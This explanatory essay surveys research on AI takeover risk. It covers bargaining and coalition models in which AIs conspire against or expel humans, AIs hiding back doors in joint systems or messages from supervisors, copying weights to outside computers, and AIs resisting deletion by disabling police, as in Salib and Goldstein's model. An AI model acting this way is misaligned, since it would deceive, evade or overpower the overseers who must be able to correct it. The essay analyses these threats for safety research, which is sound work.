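Private information can cause a fight even when both sides could have accepted a deal. Suppose two AIs both want a group of data centres, and a fight would cost each of them a tenth of what the data centres are worth. The stronger AI knows it has a 90 percent chance of winning, so it won't settle for less than 80 percent of them. The weaker AI thinks its rival's chance is only 60 percent, so it won't give up more than 70 percent, and they fight. If both had known the true odds, any split that gave the stronger AI between 80 and 100 percent would have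 left neither worse off than fighting. The stronger AI could prove its strength by revealing its weapons, but this might show its rival how to defend against them.

The commitment problem remains even when both AIs know the odds. Suppose they agree that the stronger one would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the destruction by drawing lots with the same odds. But if the stronger AI lost the draw, nothing would prevent it from attacking anyway, still with a 90 percent chance of winning. The weaker AI would have to win both the draw and the war to survive, which cuts its chance from 10 percent to 1 percent, so it refuses to draw lots. A promise of compensation wouldn't persuade it either if the stronger AI could later take the compensation back.

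Hammond (2025), in a report on the risks from many interacting AIs, lists both problems among seven risk factors. If AIs can't make reliable agreements, they will find it harder to conspire against humans but also harder to keep the peace.

Mind-reading might remove both obstacles, but today's AIs are poorly suited to it. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and are more like brains than like software with provable behaviour. He thinks sharing weights might help a little, but isn't sure it would give AIs any advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. This seems to understate the AIs' advantage. When Filan said that researchers can examine every artificial neuron and record all of an AI's training data, Assadi agreed that the study of AI models is ahead of human neuroscience.

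An AI helping to build a treaty bot could hide a back door in it and later use this to take control. *A common sense case* concedes in a footnote that each AI might try to sabotage the joint project in its own favour. It answers that humans sometimes negotiate treaties successfully, and that cryptography might let the parties approve a design only if it has the values they agreed on. Nobody yet knows how to write such a test, because it would need a precise mathematical description of what an AI values, and researchers can't currently extract one from a neural network.

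AIs with different owners have another reason to stay opaque to each other. A company would be reluctant to let a competitor's AI inspect its own AI, which might contain trade secrets, but it would want to inspect that AI itself for signs of disloyalty. Many of the methods that would help AIs trust each other would also help their owners catch disloyal ones. If an AI can prove to another AI that it isn't planning a betrayal, its developer could ask for the same proof. AIs could still be able to check each other when their owners can't, if inspection requires a superhuman mind or if the AIs discover a method and keep it secret.

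Humans have one body each, so it is hard for them to hide from someone they have cheated. An AI that can copy itself to computers all over the world might be able to break an agreement and disappear.

Barnett thinks even copies of one model need not share goals, partly because developers often give them further training for different jobs. He thinks AIs will gradually get better at coordinating, so people should notice power becoming concentrated before AIs can act as a single group. He expects humans to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people.

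Even if Barnett is right about the pace, people may not fix a problem they notice. They noticed climate change decades ago and still haven't solved it. AIs also don't need perfect coordination to be dangerous, since human conspirators have carried out coups relying only on ordinary trust.

### A game with two AIs and humans

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models power struggles in regimes where nobody can make a binding promise and a ruling group can turn on its own members. In a simple version, each player has a fixed amount of power, and a group with more than half of the total can expel everybody else. The remaining members divide the resources in proportion to their power, so each would like the group to be small. But the group can then split again under the same rule, so nobody joins a group that would expel them next.

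The model isn't about AI, and the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose two AIs have 5 and 4 units of power, and humans, acting together, have 2. The total is 11, so a group needs more than 5.5 for a majority.

- The two AIs have 9 units between them, enough to expel the humans. The stronger AI would then hold 5 of the 9 and could expel the weaker one, so the weaker AI refuses to join.
- The stronger AI and the humans have 7. The AI would then hold 5 of the 7 and could expel the humans, so they refuse.
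- The weaker AI and the humans have 6. The AI would hold 4 of the 6, so again the humans refuse.

No two of the three form a coalition, so all three survive. The humans are safe even though they are the weakest, because each AI needs a partner and no partnership would last.

If the humans have only 0.5 units, the total is 9.5 and the stronger AI holds more than half, so it expels everyone else, including the weaker AI. The outcome changes when the humans have 1 unit, the gap between the two AIs. Above that, the humans and the weaker AI together outweigh the stronger one.

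This protection disappears if the AIs grow and the humans don't. If both AIs become ten times as powerful, they have 50 and 40 units, and the humans need more than 10 to be safe. Their 2 units no longer protect them, even though the AIs are as evenly matched as before.

Adding a third AI doesn't necessarily make things worse. Suppose one with 6 units joins the original three players, who hold 11 units between them. The three can expel the newcomer, and none of them could safely turn on the other two afterwards. Each would also get a smaller share in any other stable group, so the strongest AI loses. Similarly, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* expects weaker AIs to unite against a leader. Real coalitions are harder to form. The second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful one together, but they rarely try.

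The result also depends on the rule that more than half the power is enough to expel someone. If defenders have an advantage, so that expelling someone takes more than 60 percent, the two AIs in the original example can still expel the humans, because they hold 82 percent of the total. The stronger AI then has only 56 percent of what is left, which isn't enough to expel the weaker one, so the AIs can form a safe partnership without trusting each other. Better defences, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend, could therefore hurt humans if they protect AIs from each other but leave humans exposed. An exact tie between the AIs is just as bad for humans. If both AIs have 5 units, neither can expel the other, so they can safely expel the humans.

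Binding promises change the game much more. The table shows what each player would get in the original example if a group could form and stay together.

| Group that stays together | Stronger AI | Weaker AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| The two AIs | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| The stronger AI and the humans | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| The weaker AI and the humans | 0% | 67% | 33% |

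If the AIs can make binding deals with each other but not with humans, they form a pair and both gain. With the humans at 0.5, the stronger AI could win without any promises, so the humans lose either way. But if humans could make binding deals too, they would be the best partner for either AI, because they bring enough power to win and claim a smaller share than the other AI would. The weaker AI would get 67 percent with the humans and 44 percent with the other AI. In this example, the humans are excluded more because they can't make binding deals than because they are weak.

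Assadi makes a related argument without numbers. He imagines a world with humans, weak AIs, better AIs and excellent AIs. If the AIs expropriate the humans for having become useless, the weak AIs will realise that they could be next. Filan objected that the AIs could expropriate only those who no longer contribute. Assadi answered that the weak AIs will become obsolete one day too, and will still own property when that happens. His argument requires AI progress to continue and older AIs to fall behind. It is weaker if developers can keep upgrading the same AIs, although Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too.

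Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that robbing humans would make an AI look dangerous to other AIs. If you saw a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he steals from people. An AI could likewise be reliable toward other AIs and ruthless toward humans. Whether weak AIs feel safe therefore depends on whether they think humans lost their property for being human or for being useless.

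### Why AIs might prefer each other as allies

Hanson accepts that AIs may become very powerful but doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo, who debated this with him online, expects AIs' goals to differ systematically from humans' unless people solve alignment first. He thinks even AIs that disagreed with each other would then see "AIs against humans" as the obvious dividing line. Game theorists call such an obvious point of agreement a Schelling point.

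Kokotajlo also asked which other coalition would last. Humans and most of the AIs might unite against one dangerous AI, but the coalition could then target someone else. AIs would keep gaining power relative to humans, so humans would eventually be more of a burden than a help to whichever side they were on. An AI might also find it easier to win human support by lying than by offering anything real. He thought rival factions might never form if the leading AIs were copies of one model or had very similar training.

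Kokotajlo had given horses as an example of a species that humans ganged up on. Hanson agreed that horses are terrible at coordinating compared with humans, but said that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society with each one serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo replied that building the AIs is a huge advantage only if people use it, either to solve alignment or to limit what AIs can do.

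Kokotajlo illustrated this with an imaginary island called Atlantis. Europeans discover it in 1500 and are too weak to conquer it, so they trade. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and entrepreneurs, but their religion forbids them to learn any European language or understand European ideas. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy, including research. He thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, long before then, even though every European began as their servant or employee.

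The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks a gradual start is enough to keep humans safe. It is weaker evidence that AIs would unite, because it assumes that the Europeans would side with each other. They would share languages and a homeland, whereas two AIs that work for rival companies might have more in common with their own employers than with each other.

Assadi therefore asks why each side wouldn't include both humans and AIs. He notes that most ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and that the most advanced AIs don't seem to have an alien culture. But he thinks a shared grievance could make "AIs against humans" the natural division. If people deny all AIs any rights, AIs with nothing else in common have a reason to revolt together.

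*A common sense case* offers a different explanation, which doesn't require AIs to like each other or share any values. In its example, a tribe's land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two nations meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, and the nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in other negotiations. The second nation works out what is happening and makes a counter-offer better than anything the tribe could have proposed. The nations then divide the land.

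AIs could negotiate with each other thousands of times while humans were still discussing their first proposal. They might also hide messages from human supervisors in ordinary text. Stopping them from communicating may be difficult, and the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents were already communicating in July 2026. But fast communication doesn't make a promise believable. The two nations in the story could already deal with each other as governments, and each would survive if the other broke the agreement, while AIs planning a takeover might not survive a betrayal.

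### What humans could offer

If several misaligned AIs were planning a takeover, humans could openly promise a reward to any AI that informed on the others, and a single informer might be enough to expose them all. The reward needed would depend on how much each AI expected to gain from the takeover.

Suppose 20 AIs plan to divide everything equally, and each believes the plan has a 50 percent chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. Each expects 2.5 percent of the world's resources on average, so any reliable offer from humans above that should win one over. If an AI thinks humans have only a one-in-four chance of keeping their word, the offer must exceed 10 percent. With two conspirators instead of 20, even a reliable offer would have to exceed 25 percent. A larger conspiracy is therefore easier to break, as long as its members don't find out about the offer and make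 counteroffers.

An AI with diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources matters less to it than the one before, could be bought off with far fewer resources. It might prefer a small, safe fortune to a gamble on a twentieth of everything. An AI that wants as much as possible, and values every extra unit equally, would take the most resources to buy off, which would leave humans with a smaller stake.

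Supporters of this approach think humans can make more credible promises than conspiring AIs can. People can make promises through courts and contracts, which they already want to preserve for their own reasons. A conspiring AI is lying to its developers and planning to break the law, so its fellow conspirators have reason to doubt its promises. Revolutionaries have often turned on each other after winning because they had destroyed the rules that might have restrained them.

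Sceptics answer that the conspiring AIs could avoid relying on promises by arranging the takeover so that each controlled something the others needed, such as chip factories or power stations. In the coalition game, this means choosing a distribution of power in which nobody could expel anyone else. It would be difficult to arrange in secret, but nobody has shown that it's impossible.

People would also have to judge whether an informer was telling the truth. If one AI accused another of plotting, people might understand some of the evidence, such as records of the accused trying to copy its weights to an outside computer. If the plot were more technical, they might not be able to tell which AI was lying. The informer could also be misaligned, and might be accusing a rival to get rid of it.

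Humans may never make a serious offer, even if one would work. They have ignored plenty of cheap ways to reduce other risks, whereas developers will keep making AIs smarter until the AIs stop missing good deals. But a few people with enough money could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity, and an AI with strongly diminishing returns to resources might be satisfied with a large amount of cryptocurrency.

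A few people wouldn't be enough to make a credible offer to an AI that wants more than money. The AI would probably need legal rights that later governments would find hard to cancel, or the power to punish those governments if they tried. Only a government could plausibly grant either. The power to punish a broken promise would make the offer more credible, but a misaligned AI could also use that power against the people who made the offer.

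## Models of conflict and trade between AIs and humans

An AI or coalition strong enough to defeat humanity would still have to decide how much to take. If it tried to take everything, war would destroy some of what it wanted, and people would soon stop producing things they expected to lose. A few economists, philosophers and lawyers have tried to work out how far the prospect of these losses would protect humans.

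### Why the stronger side might settle

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*, starts by observing that most conflicts don't end in war. He uses the bargaining model that political scientists developed to explain wars between states. In the model, two sides want the same resources. They can agree on a division or fight, and if they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed.

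Suppose an AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a war against humans, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 60 percent of the prize and humans with 20 percent. Any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80 percent, and humans the rest, is therefore at least as good as war for both.

By the same arithmetic, humans can keep less as the AI becomes more likely to win. If its chance of winning rises to 0.95, it won't accept less than 85 percent, so humans get 15 percent at most. If it is certain to win and fighting costs it nothing, it has no reason to leave them anything. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human abilities whose combined power rivals that of a state. He leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, a case he compares to people stepping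 on anthills.

Humans can improve their bargaining position by raising the cost of war to the AI as well as by improving their own odds of winning. If a war would cost the AI 30 percent of the prize instead of 10, it would accept a settlement giving it 65 percent, even with a 0.95 chance of winning.

AIs and humans may both want a deal and still fail to reach one, usually because they disagree about who would win a conflict or can't trust each other to keep the deal. Conflicts between AIs usually have the same causes.

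Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree unusually often about the odds of winning a war. There has never been a war between them, so neither side has a record to learn from. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into its chances in a war, and a weapon that works against people may do nothing to software. Shared uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war, but humans and AIs may analyse the evidence very differently, and people who regard AIs as mere tools may not believe that humans could lose.

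Rapid progress in AI causes a problem even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war. Suppose the economy produces 100 units this year and 100 next year. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.8, but the AI would win a war next year with probability 0.9. A war today decides who gets both years' output and costs each side 20 units, while a war next year costs each side 10.

Humans can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 units if they fight now. If they wait, the AI won't accept less than 80 units next year, which leaves them 20. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would get only 120 in total, so they attack. The AI would promise to take just 50 units next year to avoid a war today, from which it can expect only 20. Humans would also gain from that deal, but nothing would force the AI to keep it once it became stronger.

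This is a commitment problem, and it gives the AI a reason to strike first if it expects humans to attack. Slow changes in power are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust the terms. Goldstein worries about sudden changes, which could happen if AIs gain new abilities unexpectedly or start improving themselves. Some possible deals would also change the balance of power, weakening the AI in every later negotiation if it agrees to have an off-switch, or weakening humans if they let it improve itself.

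A war might also be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes stop at a border or spare civilians because each side expects the other to do the same. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians or cities, and that their data centres may be inside human cities. Humans also couldn't respond to a biological attack with one of their own. He suggests making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also recommends measuring AI abilities better and capping their growth, which would address the causes of war more directly.

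### Giving AIs legal rights

Trade is another way to make peace more valuable. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein) proposes that capable AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and their interests often differ from their customers'.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AIs toward conflict. An AI is the property of the company that developed it. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the law allows this. The AI can't pursue its own goals after it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable the police and the government, because they would help the company. The table shows what each side gets in their model.

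| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In a model of conflict between humans and AIs, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gives a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AIs doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose.

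In one version of the model, a ban on deleting AIs keeps them from rebelling. Humans still make AIs work for them but treat them better, so the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs obey because rebelling would get them only 1,000. But Salib and Goldstein show that this peace is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, since humans get less whenever they treat AIs better.

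Contracts differ because both sides gain from each one. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time. A court can enforce a small contract like this, and neither side loses much if the other breaks it. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could abolish the courts.

In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if the discount per exchange is small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an infinite number of them is worth only 3,000, less than the gain from attacking. Frequent trade keeps the discount per exchange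 small. Someone who values next year's gains 5 percent less than this year's would need only about 90 exchanges a year for trade to be worth more than attacking.

The fixed prize of 5,000 is harder to defend. In the model, the gains from trade continue indefinitely, but victory brings a single payoff. A victorious AI could keep using everything it had seized. If that were worth 4 per round, the total gains from trade at 3 per round would never exceed the gains from victory.

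Humans and AIs could still attack each other after AIs get rights, because neither side wants to be peaceful if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. They cite an experiment in which randomly chosen Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. The result supports the idea that trade can make people more peaceful, but the Israelis were dealing with people of similar ability.

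Property rights would also make AIs more powerful, which could worsen the problem of shifting power. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits would slow the shift, but an AI that can invest its earnings will still become richer. People who foresee this may want to cancel its rights while they can, and the AI may expect them to.

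### How much a patient AI would take

An AI too strong for any court to control might still leave people with something. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips, cares nothing for human welfare, and needs zinc, which humans own. He asks when it would buy the zinc and when it would steal it in four situations, each worse for humans than the last.

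In the first, humans can still punish the AI, such as by cutting its electricity. The AI trades if it believes they would punish theft, which depends on how much they would lose by doing so. If humans lose 30 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, the threat is believable. If the AI steals only 10 at a time, humans lose more by punishing each theft than they save. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. A government that expected many small thefts would have a reason to punish the first, but his one-round model leaves this out.

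In the second situation, punishment no longer works, but there are several equally strong AIs and people can move from one to another. An AI that takes too much drives away its producers, so it may take a little each year instead. This protection is weaker if the AIs agree not to compete for people. It protects skills better than land or mines, which people can't take with them.

In the third, one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. It can seize everything now, after which people produce much less, or it can tax them every year and leave enough to make work worthwhile. Seizing everything gives it S in the first year and s in each later year, while taxing gives it T every year. The discount factor δ is how much the AI values a unit next year relative to a unit now, so a more patient AI has a δ closer to 1.

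Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI. Seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is how much more the AI gets this year by stealing instead of taxing. On the left, S − s is how much less there is to seize once people have lost everything, discounted by δ because the drop comes a year later.

Suppose seizing everything brings in 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing brings in 40 a year. The AI then taxes if its discount factor, δ, is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At that value, both choices are worth 120 to it. To an AI with a δ of 0.95, taxing is worth 800 and seizing everything is worth 290.

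Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects to lose power soon has less reason to wait. If its discount factor δ would otherwise be 0.95 and it has a one-in-three chance each year of losing control to a rival, its effective δ is about 0.63, which is low enough that it seizes everything.

Taxed humans would survive, but they wouldn't have much of a stake. The AI would leave them only what kept them productive, and they couldn't enforce a claim to more. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery, where an AI would pay for people's food, healthcare and education if doing so raised output. He adds that an AI might limit its own power, perhaps with a fixed tax rate, to encourage people to invest. Such a limit would give people something closer to a real stake if the AI couldn't later remove it.

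The last situation is a single encounter, so the AI gains nothing from keeping people productive. Humans respond by making only enough zinc for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so it may pay in advance for more. If trade is worth 100 to it and ignoring humans is worth 60, it pays if it values zinc delivered later at least 60 percent as much as zinc today. The game ends when humans deliver, so the AI can't take its payment back. In reality it might be able to, unless it had paid with knowledge, such as the formula for a medicine.

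### Whether AIs would still need people

Thompson's result depends on the AI earning less each year after robbing people than it would by taxing them. This is plausible if the zinc comes from human work. But an AI might want people's land and power stations more than their work, and might run those assets better without people. The table keeps the first year's theft at 100 and the tax at 40, and varies only what the AI earns in later years from what it seized.

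| Yearly earnings after the theft | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 45 | None |

If an AI would earn 45 a year after stealing from humans and 40 a year otherwise, it will steal however patient it is. A more patient AI has a stronger reason to steal, because it cares more about the extra 5 in every future year.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need humans, and says it would have little reason to steal from them. If its activities harmed people, for example through pollution, they might pay it to stop. This argument holds if the AI wants nothing humans own, but an AI that has no use for workers could still want their land, and it wouldn't accept payment in things it could take.

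The main reason to think AIs would keep needing people is comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that is better than humans at everything might still pay them to do its less valuable jobs.

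AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Suppose repairing a server takes an AI-controlled robot one hour of chip time and one unit of energy, while a human needs no chip time but ten units of energy for food, heating and transport. An AI that is short of chips would hire the human, but one that is short of energy would do the job itself and would also benefit from taking the energy that the human uses to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

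AIs may well be short of chips at first. But making chips takes energy, materials and land, so an AI that builds enough factories will eventually compete with humans for them. Comparative advantage also explains only why trade is better than no trade, not why it is better than theft. An AI could take someone's land and still employ them, or force them to work.

AIs would have reason to trade for resources that humans own even if human work weren't worth buying, but only until they had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein mention that people might prolong the peace with a system that would destroy resources AIs value if they took over. As in the bargaining model, this threat could give AIs more to lose from war, but it would also create a risk of accidents.

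Assadi borrows Katja Grace's reply to the argument that superintelligences might not trade with us, just as people don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a wage. AIs can talk to humans, so they don't face this obstacle. The reply makes trade with AIs more plausible, but it doesn't show that they would respect our property, since people might hire ants to clean pipes and still build houses on their nests.

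### Property as a convention

Assadi's argument applies even if AIs don't need human workers. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next. People would invest and work less, and the losses would far exceed the gain.

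By this argument, property is a convention that protects each owner because it protects the others. AIs that owned property would have a reason to preserve the convention, even if humans only lived on their investments. Assadi therefore wants AIs to have property rights. In his interview with Filan, he limits this to AIs with consistent long-term goals, which he doesn't think today's systems have. He also acknowledges Hanson's older essay *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), whose title sums up the approach of relying more on shared laws than on shared values.

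A simple calculation shows how much AIs must fear for their own property before robbing humans stops being worthwhile. Suppose humans own a tenth of everything and 100 equal AIs own the rest, so each AI has 0.9 percent. If the AIs divide up the humans' property, each has 1 percent. But if the robbery creates more than a 10 percent chance that an AI later loses everything, that AI is worse off on average. If humans owned only 1 percent, any chance above 1 percent would be enough. AIs therefore gain less from robbing humans as the human share shrinks, although robbing a tiny group might also make fewer AIs fear that they could be next.

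AIs could replace the present convention with another one. Assadi considers three alternatives:

- **Property for one superintelligence.** A single dominant AI has nobody else to frighten, so the argument doesn't apply to it.
- **Property for the best coordinators.** AIs that cooperate far better than humans could respect one another's property and take everyone else's.
- **Property for AIs only.** AIs could treat the line between AIs and humans as the boundary of the convention.

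Assadi considers the first unlikely because he doubts that AI will improve so suddenly. He answers the second by comparing Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi expects humans to keep the forms of property they understand while AIs use more complicated ones. On the third, he expects alliances to mix humans and AIs, as long as AIs have rights.

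The Amazon example leaves out the police. The ice cream seller is safe partly because the government is stronger than Amazon and would punish it for robbing him. If AIs ran the police and the courts, the seller would depend on them to keep enforcing his rights. Assadi could answer that the AIs would enforce those rights to protect the convention, but the example can't show that because Amazon doesn't run the courts.

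Assadi also thinks property rights would encourage companies to build safer AIs. A company could recover its training costs only if its AI willingly handed over some of its wages. Filan suggested that this might amount to a pause on AI development, since few companies would pay to build something that could keep its earnings. Assadi replied that developers could receive a fixed share, and that a pause would make sense if nobody could build AIs willing to pay.

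Filan also noted that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it do anything else, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi agreed that this would be true if alignment lasted forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations, and wants property rights to protect humans when that happens.

### Whether AIs would leave humans out of the convention

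Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs might respect each other's property, but they don't accept that this would protect human property. In their example of a city run by mice, people could rob the mice without worrying about their own homes, just as a man who takes a hen's eggs doesn't alarm his neighbours.

The precedent would matter even less if AIs could inspect each other's minds for plans to steal. Assadi says his argument holds if AIs still predict each other's behaviour from their past actions. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how well advanced AIs will be able to inspect each other.

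Assadi expects weaker AIs to defend human property because they will become obsolete one day too. But some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagines a case where these AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same pay, and the strongest could lose more than they gained.

The strongest AIs could then also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors can't copy themselves, so conquest may be more tempting for AIs. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, and that weak AIs might blow up their own data centre rather than let it be seized. He also expects small, cheap models to remain useful for simple jobs, so the strongest AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. Filan thought valuable computers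 might become much harder to break, and the two agreed that this was an open question.

Filan pointed out that pigs can, in some sense, understand not wanting to be killed, but people kill them anyway. If fear of setting a bad precedent were a strong motive, people who expect superintelligent AI might treat animals better in the hope that AIs would treat humans better. He believes that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most of them still eat meat.

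Assadi replied that animals don't respect a rule against killing either. He also said that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs would know from the start that more capable AIs were coming. He added that he might become vegetarian again. His reply explains why the comparison isn't exact, but the example is still evidence that people can foresee a precedent and ignore it.

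Humans might also be unable to take part in some future form of cooperation, just as animals can't take part in ours. Filan thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already discovered every major way of cooperating. Assadi answered that AIs would worry about being left out of the next advance themselves, so they would hesitate to exclude those who had missed the last one. This would help humans only while AIs expect further advances that might leave them behind.

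Even if robbing humans is a bad idea for nearly every AI, a few might try it. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some property, and that one theft could lead to others by weakening the convention against theft. At that rate, if 200 AIs acted independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one tried. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the other AIs might stop the thief to protect the system.

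He also expects AIs to end up owning most of the world's property without stealing it, because they will earn more than humans and invest the money. The convention might therefore protect what humans already own while humans' share of the economy keeps shrinking.

### How much depends on the speed of progress

Assadi's argument depends heavily on a gradual takeoff, because AIs have to spend long enough working, trading and saving within the human property system to have something to lose. He gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5 to 10 percent chance, partly because chips and outside data would be scarce. He accepts that property rights wouldn't stop a single AI that could do everything it needed by itself. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the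 remaining risk comes from a sudden takeoff.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal needs time for a different reason. It applies to AIs that are strong enough to threaten humans but not certain to win. If AIs pass through that stage in a few weeks, courts and legislatures will hardly have time to recognise their rights, let alone build a record of keeping contracts with them.

Thompson's result depends on how long the AI needs human workers. It doesn't directly depend on how quickly the AI took power, because he assumes a monopolist that has already won. A software explosion could produce a superintelligence while people still ran most of the mines, farms and power stations, and the AI would lose a lot by robbing them then. Their protection would weaken as the AI built robots to replace them. A slower takeoff might leave humans worse off at the moment of takeover if robots were already doing that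 work.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the mice depends on how large the gap in ability eventually becomes, and a slow takeoff could lead to the same gap as a fast one. Assadi expects that by the time the gap is that large, AIs will be "stuck with" a property system descended from ours, because changing it would be too disruptive. That is most plausible if AIs still can't fully read or trust one another. If they can, they could agree on a new system that leaves humans out, however long they had lived under the old one.

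## Whether humans could live as owners once AI does the work

Humans could also lose control of the economy without anyone seizing it. AIs would do nearly all the work, courts would keep enforcing contracts, and people would live on dividends, rents and government payments. Their stake would then depend on how long they kept their assets and whether governments kept taxing the AI economy for their benefit.

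### The pensioner comparison

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and economics, thinks humans could keep living as owners. He expects AIs to outcompete people at every kind of work, so humanity's whole stake would depend on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. But people start with nearly everything an AI economy needs. They own the chips and factories, can do physical jobs that will be hard for the first capable AIs, and have the money to buy what AIs produce. A group of AIs could build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster if it leased car factories and bought electricity from humans. Patel therefore expects AIs that accept human law to outcompete those that leave.

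Patel's model for the later stage is the pension system. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income pays roughly a fifth of it to old people. Workers pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, not because they love the elderly. AIs might support humans for the same reason, but Patel thinks they could defect if the tax rate were 99 percent or if the law didn't let them work at all. He also worries that strict countries would drive AI growth to places with hardly any taxes or oversight.

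How heavy the burden on AIs becomes depends on whether humans receive a fixed amount or a fixed share of output. Suppose the AI economy produces 100 units a year and humans receive 20. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports that Silicon Valley's optimists expect growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, a payment fixed at 20 units would take only about 2 percent of output after ten years. If humans instead took a fifth of output every year, the burden would never get lighter, and AIs would gain more each year by escaping it. A fixed amount is easier to sustain, but it leaves humans with a shrinking share.

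Pensioners also have advantages that humans might lack once AI does the work. They vote, they raised many of the people who now support them, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves, which AIs never will. But rich countries also support people who have never been able to work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point to the large transfers that nearly every developed country makes to the destitute, the disabled and the elderly, and see no law of nature that would stop such transfers from continuing indefinitely. Those transfers show that people needn't be productive to receive support, although the taxpayers and officials who provide it are still human.

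### Why a state might stop looking after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would keep serving people they no longer needed. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work and thought. People easily overlook how much the need for human work matters, because nobody has seen a society without it.

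Governments currently need their citizens' taxes. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt, and officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could replace all of these people and provide most of the tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or similar sources and so can listen less to its citizens. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which the rich and powerful no longer depend on workers. They would then have no incentive to support a basic income, and would have reason to undo older reforms such as public education.

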